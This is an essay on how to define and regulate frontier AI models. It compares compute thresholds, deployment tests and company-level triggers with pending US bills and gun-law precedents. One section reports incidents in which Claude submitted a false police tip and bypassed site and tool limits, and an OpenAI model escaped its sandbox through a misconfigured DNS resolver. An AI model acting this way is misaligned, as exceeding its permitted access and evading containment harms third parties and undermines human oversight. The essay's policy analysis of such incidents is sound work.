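In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a more practical version, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. According to AI-Radar's summary, the article argues that licences and restrictions on open weights will fail because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, and that the rules will hurt companies that obey them while less scrupulous ones get around them. It proposes classing each deployment by risk and scaling its duties to match, so that an ordinary consumer chatbot, for example,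 would need transparency and rules on acceptable use. This is close to a deployment test, and it would leave harmless uses of a powerful model nearly free of regulation, as Newsom wanted in 2024. But easy copying is a problem for this approach too, because a regulator of uses has to find every user of a model, whereas a regulator of releases has to find only its developer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024) that safety does not belong to the model itself. They consider a criminal who asks a model to write a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email itself is just persuasive writing, perhaps about an urgent deadline at work. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To refuse phishing emails reliably, a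 model would have to refuse to write any emails, so the defence has to be elsewhere, for example in the software that screens messages and web pages.

According to an article in Fortune (2026), regulators who certify a model before release would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and context, including tools that do not exist yet. The article therefore recommends evaluating models continuously in the real world, under rules like those for drivers and doctors.

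Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for phishing and most everyday fraud, but it is much less convincing for the encryption scheme. Plenty of people can write a persuasive email, and the email does nothing without the fraudulent page it links to. Someone with a working attack on a widely used encryption scheme already has most of what the crime requires, and very few people could produce one without the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That view seems better, because the case for looking only at the use weakens as a model adds more to what its user could do unaided.

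### A false tip and a leaky sandbox

Lists of uses and bans on misuse both assume that a person has put the model to some use. In two incidents in 2026, a model did something that nobody had asked for.

On 18 July Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller, cheaper models. The test had Claude invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

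Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise.

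None of the laws on uses fits the Philadelphia case. Annex III covers systems that the police use, but here the police were affected by a system that someone else used. Colorado's law concerns decisions about consumers, and Claude made none. The Texas attorney general would have to show an intention that nobody at Anthropic had. A capability threshold would not have helped either, since filling in a web form takes no dangerous skill. The incident was possible because Claude had a live internet connection and a task it could finish without anyone's approval. Both are deployment variables, and Anthropic responded by changing the first, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

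OpenAI's incident is a harder case for a deployment test, because the company was already restricting how the model ran. It was training a research model in a sandbox with no internet connection. On 20 September the model gained limited internet access by exploiting a badly configured DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into network addresses. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the details in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Monitoring software detected this, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

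The research model had no customers and no internet access, which put it in the safest class on paper, but a single configuration mistake would have moved it to a much more dangerous one. The Texas judges faced the same problem with the BB gun, which lacked only its pellets. A regulator reviewing a deployment plan should therefore ask what the model could reach if any one control failed, and class the deployment accordingly. A deployment with two independent barriers would then be in a safer class than a deployment with one.

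OpenAI's new arrangements suggest further requirements. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its central control system can block a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also has its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox, and it admits that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee a more capable model will stay inside.

"Deployment" must also include training and internal testing, or the rule will cover neither incident, because both happened before any customer was involved. This definition is wider than the one in SB 53.

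### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone in the world can use the model, choose its tools and degree of autonomy, and strip out its safeguards. The only safe assumption is the worst case for each of these variables, so a deployment test becomes a test of what the model can do. The developer has to run that test before publication because it cannot recall the copies.

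Use-based rules still apply to anyone who deploys a copy of an open model. A European company that builds a CV sorter from an open model will have the same duties as one that pays for a closed model. This works for companies that regulators can find and that have a reputation to protect, but a criminal group will not register its system. The IEEE Spectrum article is right that nobody can stop a model from spreading after its release, which is the best reason to look closely, before release, at the few models that could do great damage.

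The danger posed by the most capable open models is a poor reason to restrict the rest. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can study an open model in ways they cannot study a closed one. The AI Act strikes a reasonable balance by exempting open general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

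### What ordinary adopters have to do

Rules on the use of AI reach far more people than rules on frontier developers, because a great many businesses use AI and only a handful develop frontier models. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued that regulating by "use" or "risk" sounds business-friendly but often results in "a far broader regulatory scope". Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* says this argument deserves more attention.

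Colorado's attorney general's office published interim draft rules for the state's new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 6 October 2026, less than three months before companies, including banks and employers, must comply. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the office had not estimated the cost to businesses. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) points out that the office's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind it later. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged dates. It is a lobby and would prefer lighter rules anyway, but a business cannot easily plan around a promise of leniency. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), companies that also operate in California face separate rules on automated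 decisions, which start on the same day and have a very different scope.

Some European critics think the EU has only postponed the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real, because the amendment allowed more time but left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The amendment did simplify some documentation for smaller companies.

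Much of the burden comes from asking adopters about things they cannot know. A bank that buys access to a model can say what it uses the model for, which files the model can read and whether an employee makes the final decision. It has no good way to find out how easily someone could bypass the model's refusals or whether the model can break encryption. The developer can test both, but it may not know that the bank uses the model to score loans.

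A drafter could therefore assign each duty to whoever controls the factor it concerns. The developer would be responsible for the weights, the built-in safeguards and the limits on each account, and the adopter for the purpose, the tools it connects and the amount of human approval. If the furniture shop wanted its assistant to issue refunds, it would have to decide how large a refund needs an employee's approval, but it would not have to assess the model's hacking ability.

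## Combining a fixed line with a deployment test

Legislators who split duties between developers and adopters must still decide which models those duties cover. A fixed line can settle that early, and a deployment test can account for how people will use a model, so most of the rules written or proposed so far combine the two. The rules differ in which test comes first and in who loses when the evidence is unclear.

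### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars have long studied a more general version of this choice, between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for the judge and for people who must predict, or pay a lawyer to predict, what the judge will decide.

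On this account, the better choice depends largely on how often a question comes up. Studying it in advance is worthwhile when thousands of people will face it in the same form, but mostly wasted effort when cases are rare and unlike each other. US weapons law fits this pattern fairly well. Robbers often use guns, and one gun is much like another for this purpose, so legislators have settled the question for all guns at once. Riding crops and drills wrapped in plastic bags seldom come up, so courts judge them case by case.

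Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for frontier models, because they are few and differ a great deal. But a standard saves work partly because courts apply it only to the cases that go wrong. Drivers slow down for fear of a fine, for example, and nobody has to assess the careful ones. If the harm would be a catastrophe, officials must apply the standard before release, to harmless models as well as dangerous ones, which removes much of the saving.

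Kaplow also distinguished whether a rule is fixed from whether it is simple. People who argue about AI tend to confuse the two. A fixed rule can be detailed enough to fit the facts, so critics who call fixed lines crude are really objecting to their simplicity. SB 1047 covered "basic functions" because its drafters measured only compute and cost. They could have added a fixed exemption for, say, large models that a company uses only for translation, without leaving anything to an official's discretion.

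### Four ways to combine the tests

An object can meet the Texas definition of a deadly weapon by what it is, as a pistol does, or by how it is used, as Glover's pocketknife did. An AI law built the same way would regulate any model above the line, and any model below it whose planned deployment looked dangerous on review, so a developer could not avoid regulation just by training a model cheaply.

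The use limb of Texas's definition is workable because prosecutors consider only objects that turn up in crimes, so nobody has to inspect every kitchen knife in the state. An AI regulator who wanted to act before release would have to look at every model below the line, and at far more if the deployment test also applied to adopters. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example from HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on automated decisions. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk plan, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement.

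Another arrangement uses the line only to choose which models an official reviews, and the official then exempts the harmless ones. According to Biometric Update, a 2025 Senate bill would have worked roughly this way. It would have placed any system trained with more than 10^26 operations under a Department of Energy testing programme. The department would have had to start evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days of enactment. The line limits the number of reviews but leaves out any dangerous model below it.

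The EU uses a presumption that the provider may rebut. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above the EU's compute line counts as posing systemic risk. When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue under Article 52 that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate models below the line, so the EU's rule resembles the Texas one as well. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait six months and bring new reasons.

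Under the EU's presumption, a provider remains covered if it does nothing, whereas a reviewer has to reach a conclusion about each model. US criminal law limits this kind of burden-shifting. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a jury instruction may not make the accused disprove an element of the crime. A regulator that only wants a company to test and report has much more freedom to put the burden of proof on the company.

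However, Article 52 is about the characteristics of the model, so a provider probably could not rebut the presumption by showing that only a furniture shop will use it. A drafter who wants deployment to count should write that into the grounds for rebuttal. The exemption should also lapse when the deployment changes, or a company could get it for a shop's AI assistant and then publish the model's weights.

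In the last arrangement, the line determines who is covered, so no one argues about whether a model belongs in the class, and deployment determines what they owe. A developer that offers its model to the furniture shop, with a small limit on use, might owe a short notice. If it published the weights of the same model, it would owe a full set of tests with the safeguards removed. This arrangement follows the advice from *Montez* to define the thing separately from the act that triggers a consequence. It also makes mistakes about the line less serious, because a harmless model in a harmless deployment places little burden on its developer.

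### What the mistakes cost

The choice depends on how much loss each mistake causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers plan to release 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. The loss is L for missing a dangerous model, 20 for regulating a harmless one, and 1 for reviewing any model.

A fixed line alone covers 29 of the 100 models, 9 dangerous and 20 harmless. If an official instead reviews all 100 and must show that a model is dangerous before regulating it, doubtful cases go unregulated, so the official misses 3 dangerous models but wrongly regulates only 1 harmless one. If the official reviews only the 29 models above the line and each developer must show that its model is safe, doubtful cases stay regulated. The official then wrongly releases 1 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly keeps 5 of the 20 harmless ones. If either test is enough to regulate a model, the official reviews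 the 71 models below the line, finds the 1 dangerous model there and wrongly adds 1 harmless one.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models regulated | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 1 | 20 | 0 | L + 400 |
| Review of every model | 3 | 1 | 100 | 3L + 120 |
| Line, then review | 2 | 5 | 29 | 2L + 129 |
| Either test | 0 | 21 | 71 | 491 |

Reviewing every model has the lowest total of the four options when L is under 9, because 3L + 120 is then less than 2L + 129. From 9 to 181, a line followed by review has the lowest total. Above 181, 2L + 129 is more than 491, the total for classing a model as dangerous if it meets either test, which misses nothing. The line alone never has the lowest total, because it has a lower total than line-then-review only when L is above 271, where the either-test rule is lower still.

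A legislature can also do nothing, which costs 10L. That is the best choice until L reaches about 16, so reviewing every model is never best when inaction is an option.

If one unit is $100,000, regulating a harmless model costs $2 million, and a disaster at SB 53's floor of $1 billion in damage costs 10,000 units. A missed model will not always cause a disaster, so L is the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. If the probability is one in a thousand, L is 10 and the legislature should leave the models unregulated. At one in a hundred, L is 100 and it should draw a line and review the models it covers. At one in twenty, L is 500 and it should use both tests. People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about this probability, and changing how the tests are combined won't resolve that disagreement.

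The price of a review matters nearly as much. At $100,000, a review would cost little more than the $80,000 of computing spent breaking the encryption scheme in the earlier example, which was a single test of a single skill. If a review costs 10 units instead, the totals are L + 400 for the line alone, 3L + 1,020 for reviewing everything, 2L + 390 for a line followed by review, and 1,130 for either test. The line alone is then the cheapest of the four when L is between 10 and 730, though doing nothing is still cheaper when L is below about 44. A government with few skilled testers may therefore be right to rely on a line it knows is crude.

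The same numbers can be extended to the other two arrangements. Some developers won't try to rebut a rebuttable presumption. If 5 of the 15 who would have succeeded don't try, their unnecessary duties cost 100, more than three times the total cost of 29 reviews. Small companies are the least likely to try, so a presumption needs a cheap and quick way to rebut it.

Now suppose the line decides who is covered, an official spends 1 unit per model matching duties to deployment, and the resulting lighter duties cost a harmless developer 4 instead of 20. The total is L + 80 + 29, or L + 109, which is lower than the total for line-then-review at any value of L. But if the lighter duties let one more dangerous model through, the total rises to 2L + 109, which removes nearly all of the advantage. The case for this arrangement therefore depends on whether the lighter duties are enough to reveal a mistake.

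The example leaves out how developers would react. Some would redesign their models to stay below the line, and the line's errors would then grow over time.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how they combine a fixed line with a judgement about danger.

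Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the strictest form of a fixed line followed by review. No developer could release an advanced model without approval, and licensed outside organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. A slow review would therefore keep a model off the market, which protects the public if the model is dangerous but needlessly delays it if it is harmless.

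Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, writing the practice down would itself be an improvement. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Developers can't plan around an unpublished line, so it lacks the main advantage Kaplow saw in rules.

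The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. That puts the burden of proof on the developer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

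Two features of the draft address problems that neither a fixed line nor a list of uses can solve. Review would come before internal deployment, so it would cover models that no customer ever uses. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A manner-of-use test handles such actions badly.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, make companies follow limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

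The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, who released a summary of a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the same compute line as the three state laws, then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. Any developer that has trained or begun to train a model above the line must publish a report when it deploys one, and must report serious incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, it must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, an independent verification organisation must continuously assess its safety work.

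The bill comes closest to using one line to decide who is covered and a second test to decide their duties, though the second test is mostly about size. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". Because a laboratory must meet both the spending and the sales figures to leave the lowest tier, one that spends $12 billion but sells nothing stays there.

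The bill covers deployment through the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. A developer that had licensed its model to the furniture shop would therefore have to submit a new report if it later published the weights, even though the model had not changed. This is a good definition that SB 53's drafters could have used. Its one weakness is that a change counts only if it "necessitates" a new risk assessment, and the developer will usually be the first to decide whether it does. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria.

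The independent assessors would apply a standard in Kaplow's sense, asking whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Taken literally, this test is easy to pass. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion could carry a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion disaster and still have an expected net benefit of $49 billion. A cap on the risk itself would need a separate provision.

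FRONTIER also provides for emergency orders in case its paperwork requirements fail. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill says these orders can be issued against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. These orders work like a use limb because they depend on the danger at the time, not on the operations used in training. But they apply only to models above the line, so unlike the Texas use limb, they can't reach a dangerous model below it.

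The November revision keeps the general structure but has no binding federal safety standards. It also drops the July bill's ban on new state rules about the same risks. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft concerns risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk has the same floor as SB 53's, which also applies to a single incident. Such a floor limits which harms count, and is neither a line for models nor a deployment test. A model that seemed likely to cause many accidents, each killing ten people, would fall outside it.

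*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with FRONTIER's July text. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves and would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

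To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that nothing requires the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government. The practical difference is that FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop the model first and justify the order afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would presumably stay available until a judge ruled. A few weeks' delay in stopping a model that writes a shop's emails does no harm, but the same delay would defeat the purpose of the law if the model had just started attacking hospitals.

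There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's position, since a power to halt a company's main product on a preliminary finding is easy to abuse. Hashim thinks the draft reflects the company's experience as a target of the executive branch. Judicial review guards against such abuse, but it can happen after an order takes effect, as FRONTIER provides, and a short expiry date limits the damage from a bad order. Hashim, whose article is openly critical, credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

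### A waiting period for AI research

Of current proposals, California's SB 27 most cleanly combines a line that sets who is covered with a deployment rule that limits what they may do. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in early December as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, explain its terms in *Analyzing SB 27*.

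The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. From April 2027, such a developer could use only a set share of its computing power for frontier research. It would also have to wait a set time after last changing a new model's weights before using that model to automate its own research. The bill leaves both the share and the waiting time blank.

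The encryption-breaking model, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is above this line. During the waiting period, a covered developer could sell it to the furniture shop and the bank, keep testing it, and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to design its successor. Most deployment tests restrict what customers do with a model and not what the developer's staff do with it, and SB 27 does the opposite. Its supporters are mainly worried that each model will speed up work on the next until people can no longer keep up, and answering delivery questions for the furniture shop's customers does not add to that risk.

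Like the EU's list of high-risk uses, the waiting period is a fixed rule about a use. Nobody has to judge whether a particular research project is dangerous, so there is nothing to rebut and no review to pay for. But it also delays harmless research, such as work on a small efficiency gain that would have made the model cheaper to run.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about models below the line. Training methods may be improving fast enough that a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations can beat an older, larger one that has finished its waiting period. A developer could then do its research with the smaller model and avoid the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the line. They also note that start-ups could use a big developer's newest model for AI research with no wait, and that the results might reach the big developer. Independent checks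 on how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Even on an optimistic view, they expect the bill to gain about a year.

The exemption is also a mistake because the waiting period depends on what a model contributes to research, which a developer can measure without counting training operations. The bill's spending test already leaves out small companies, so the compute line isn't needed to protect them. SB 27 may also conflict with federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

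The proposals sort as follows, with the Texas weapon definition and the EU's law for comparison.

| Rule or proposal | Closest arrangement | What the deployment or use test does | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas weapon definition | Either test is enough | Adds objects that the per se limb leaves out | The prosecutor |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Rebuttable presumption, plus designation below the line | Little; rebuttal turns on the model's characteristics | The provider, if the model is above the line |
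| MONITOR Act | Line, then review | Approval comes before release | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Line, then review | Testing comes before internal or external use | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Line for coverage; company size and deployment changes for duties | A significant change in deployment requires a new report | The government, for emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation, with a court order needed to block | The court weighs the effects of blocking a model | The government |
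| California SB 27 | Line for coverage, use for duties | Bars new models from AI research for a time | Nobody; officials need not prove danger |

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the threshold that comes first in all of these AI rules with their $1 billion spending test. The test counts what a developer spent in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one, on training models with broad data to do a wide range of intellectual work at roughly human level. A company that meets the test would be accountable for all its risky activities, whichever model is involved.

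On one view, AI companies resemble banks. US regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. On this view, a frontier model is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on the company keeping up its monitoring, updates and security.

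Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire a saboteur without checking. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models: a very capable agent from which the developer has removed all secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each looks acceptable when tested alone, so a reviewer who examines models one by one, as MONITOR's would, could approve both even if they are dangerous together.

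The company trigger also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers fine-tune, combine and update their models constantly, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define which changes count. This is why FRONTIER needs its definition of "substantial modification". Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, and separately on any big decision in between, whatever the company calls the result.

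A spending trigger also removes the temptation to test half-heartedly, since a company cannot lower its spending figure much by running fewer tests.

Companies might respond by splitting their research among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because few firms are at the frontier. That seems right. The FRONTIER bill addresses the problem by counting a developer "together with its affiliates".

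The more serious objection is that spending is an even worse measure of danger than compute, since a company can spend $1 billion on salaries and failed experiments. The definition of research is also vague in places. A maker of self-driving cars or a drug company with a large AI group could dispute whether it aims at a "wide range of intellectual tasks", and a court would have to decide afterwards, as it does when applying a standard.

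Supervising companies is worthwhile only while a few firms make most of the dangerous models. In the earlier example, suppose four large companies made nine of the ten dangerous models, and supervising a company costs 60 units however many models it has. The total is then L + 240, which is lower than for a line followed by review when L is above 111, and lower than for using either test when L is below 251. But if smaller companies made three of the ten, the total is 3L + 240, which is higher than for a line followed by review at every value of L.

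Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that many firms may eventually be able to build dangerous models. They think supervising the largest developers would then still be necessary but no longer sufficient. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models might have to follow. The two worry about what such controls would do to personal liberty, and they doubt the controls would work without cooperation between countries.

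Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could be combined with a deployment test. It replaces the line that decides who is covered, and regulators could still match each company's duties to how it deploys its models. They also allow for triggers that join compute and spending with either "and" or "or". FRONTIER's upper tiers and SB 27 use "and", so they exclude both a big company with only small models and a small company with a big one. An "or" would cover both.

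That would still leave the case of the small company with a small but dangerous model. Only a test that also covers models below every line can find such a model, and in the example this takes 71 reviews. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend public money on making power grids, hospitals and similar systems harder to attack, partly by giving their defenders the most capable models.

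## Keeping the definition current and hard to avoid

Any law that covers AI models by category depends on a written definition, and engineers will keep building things its drafters did not foresee. Some will do so to escape the law, and others because the newer design works better. Gun makers have already tested legal definitions in this way, and the US Supreme Court recently decided two cases about such products.

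### A rifle that fires like a machine gun

Congress restricted machine guns in 1934, when gangsters were using them to rob banks and ambush police. It defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot, without reloading by hand, by "a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle falls outside the definition because the shooter has to pull the trigger for each shot.

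A bump stock speeds this up. This plastic casing replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The recoil from one shot pushes the rifle back, the shooter pushes it forward with his other hand, and the trigger bumps against his motionless finger and fires again. In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas within minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500.

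The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces gun laws, had concluded on more than ten occasions that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. It reversed that position after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, and in 2018 it gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Anyone who kept one risked prosecution. Michael Cargill handed in two under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor, 6–3, in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

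Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, used diagrams of the trigger's cycle to argue that each bump is a new "function of the trigger", because the shooter has to release the trigger and let it reset after every shot, with or without a bump stock. He added that even if the first pull counted for the whole burst, the burst would not be automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward with the right force.

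The rate of fire did not affect the ruling. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that an ordinary person can fire an AR-15 rifle about 60 times a minute, or 400 to 800 times with a bump stock, while the army's M16 fires 700 to 950 times a minute on automatic. Thomas replied that Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire but had not.

Sotomayor thought the phrase referred to what the shooter does, and she had good historical evidence, because the phrase came from the president of the National Rifle Association, who used it at a 1934 hearing to mean a single pull. Justice Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. He said Congress could amend the law, and suggested that it might already have done so if ATF had kept to its old view. Members had introduced bills within days of the shooting,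 but none became law.

Judges will probably treat an AI statute the same way. If the text describes a mechanism, they may apply it to that mechanism alone, even if they accept that the legislators would have wanted it to cover more. A definition based on training compute describes a mechanism, because it depends on how a developer built the model.

A definition based on speed would have required Congress to specify how skilled the shooter is, because, as Thomas pointed out, a skilled shooter can bump-fire an unmodified rifle at similar rates. People who test AI models face a similar question when they decide how hard to try to draw out a model's capabilities.

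### A pistol in a box

Nine months later, the government won a similar argument in the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm dealers to hold a licence, keep records and run background checks. The Act covers any weapon, "including a starter gun", that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive.

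Companies had begun selling gun kits that buyers could assemble at home. Some argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they needed no licence and ran no background checks on buyers. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 an ATF rule extended the Act to kits that a buyer can readily complete.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, used Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit as an example. The kit contained every part of a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one, as when someone calls a flat-packed box from IKEA a table.

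Gorsuch used the starter gun, which fires blanks at races, to judge how easy a conversion must be to count as "readily" done. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour. Since Congress had listed starter guns, a conversion of that difficulty must qualify, and the kit was no harder to convert.

The Texas judges in *Adame* did not address this question. ATF's rule addresses it with a list of factors, including the time, skill and equipment the work takes. The starter gun is a firmer guide because it gives judges a specific example to compare against. An AI statute could also include an example, for instance by stating that a model is "easily modified" if someone can strip its safeguards with no more effort than researchers needed for Llama 2-Chat 70B, where the computing cost under $200.

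The kit makers had argued that no kit could ever be a firearm, so the Court needed only one clear counterexample to rule against them. Gorsuch accepted that some kits might be too incomplete to count and left those for later cases.

### Why the government won only once

The machine-gun definition also contains the word "readily", so that word doesn't explain why Polymer80 kits and bump stocks were treated differently. The definition covers a weapon that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, as well as parts meant for converting a weapon into a machine gun. Neither clause helped ATF in *Cargill*, because the conversion has to produce something that meets the core definition. A finished Polymer80 kit is an ordinary pistol, which everyone agrees is a firearm. A rifle with a bump stock is already finished, and on Thomas's reading it still fires one shot for each function of the trigger.

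Four justices (Roberts, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett) were in the majority both times, which suggests that the wording mattered more than their attitudes to guns. Thomas dissented in the second case and accused the government of again asking the Court to rewrite a statute.

A clause about easy conversion covers things that can easily be turned into something the law regulates, but not things that are equally dangerous for another reason. If an AI law defines the regulated class by tested ability, the clause will cover a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. If the law instead uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the clause adds little, because a small model that performs well by computing for longer when it is used still falls below the threshold.

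### How an AI line ages

The work needed to convert a starter gun changes little from year to year, but the cost of using AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same trend as a fall of about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023.

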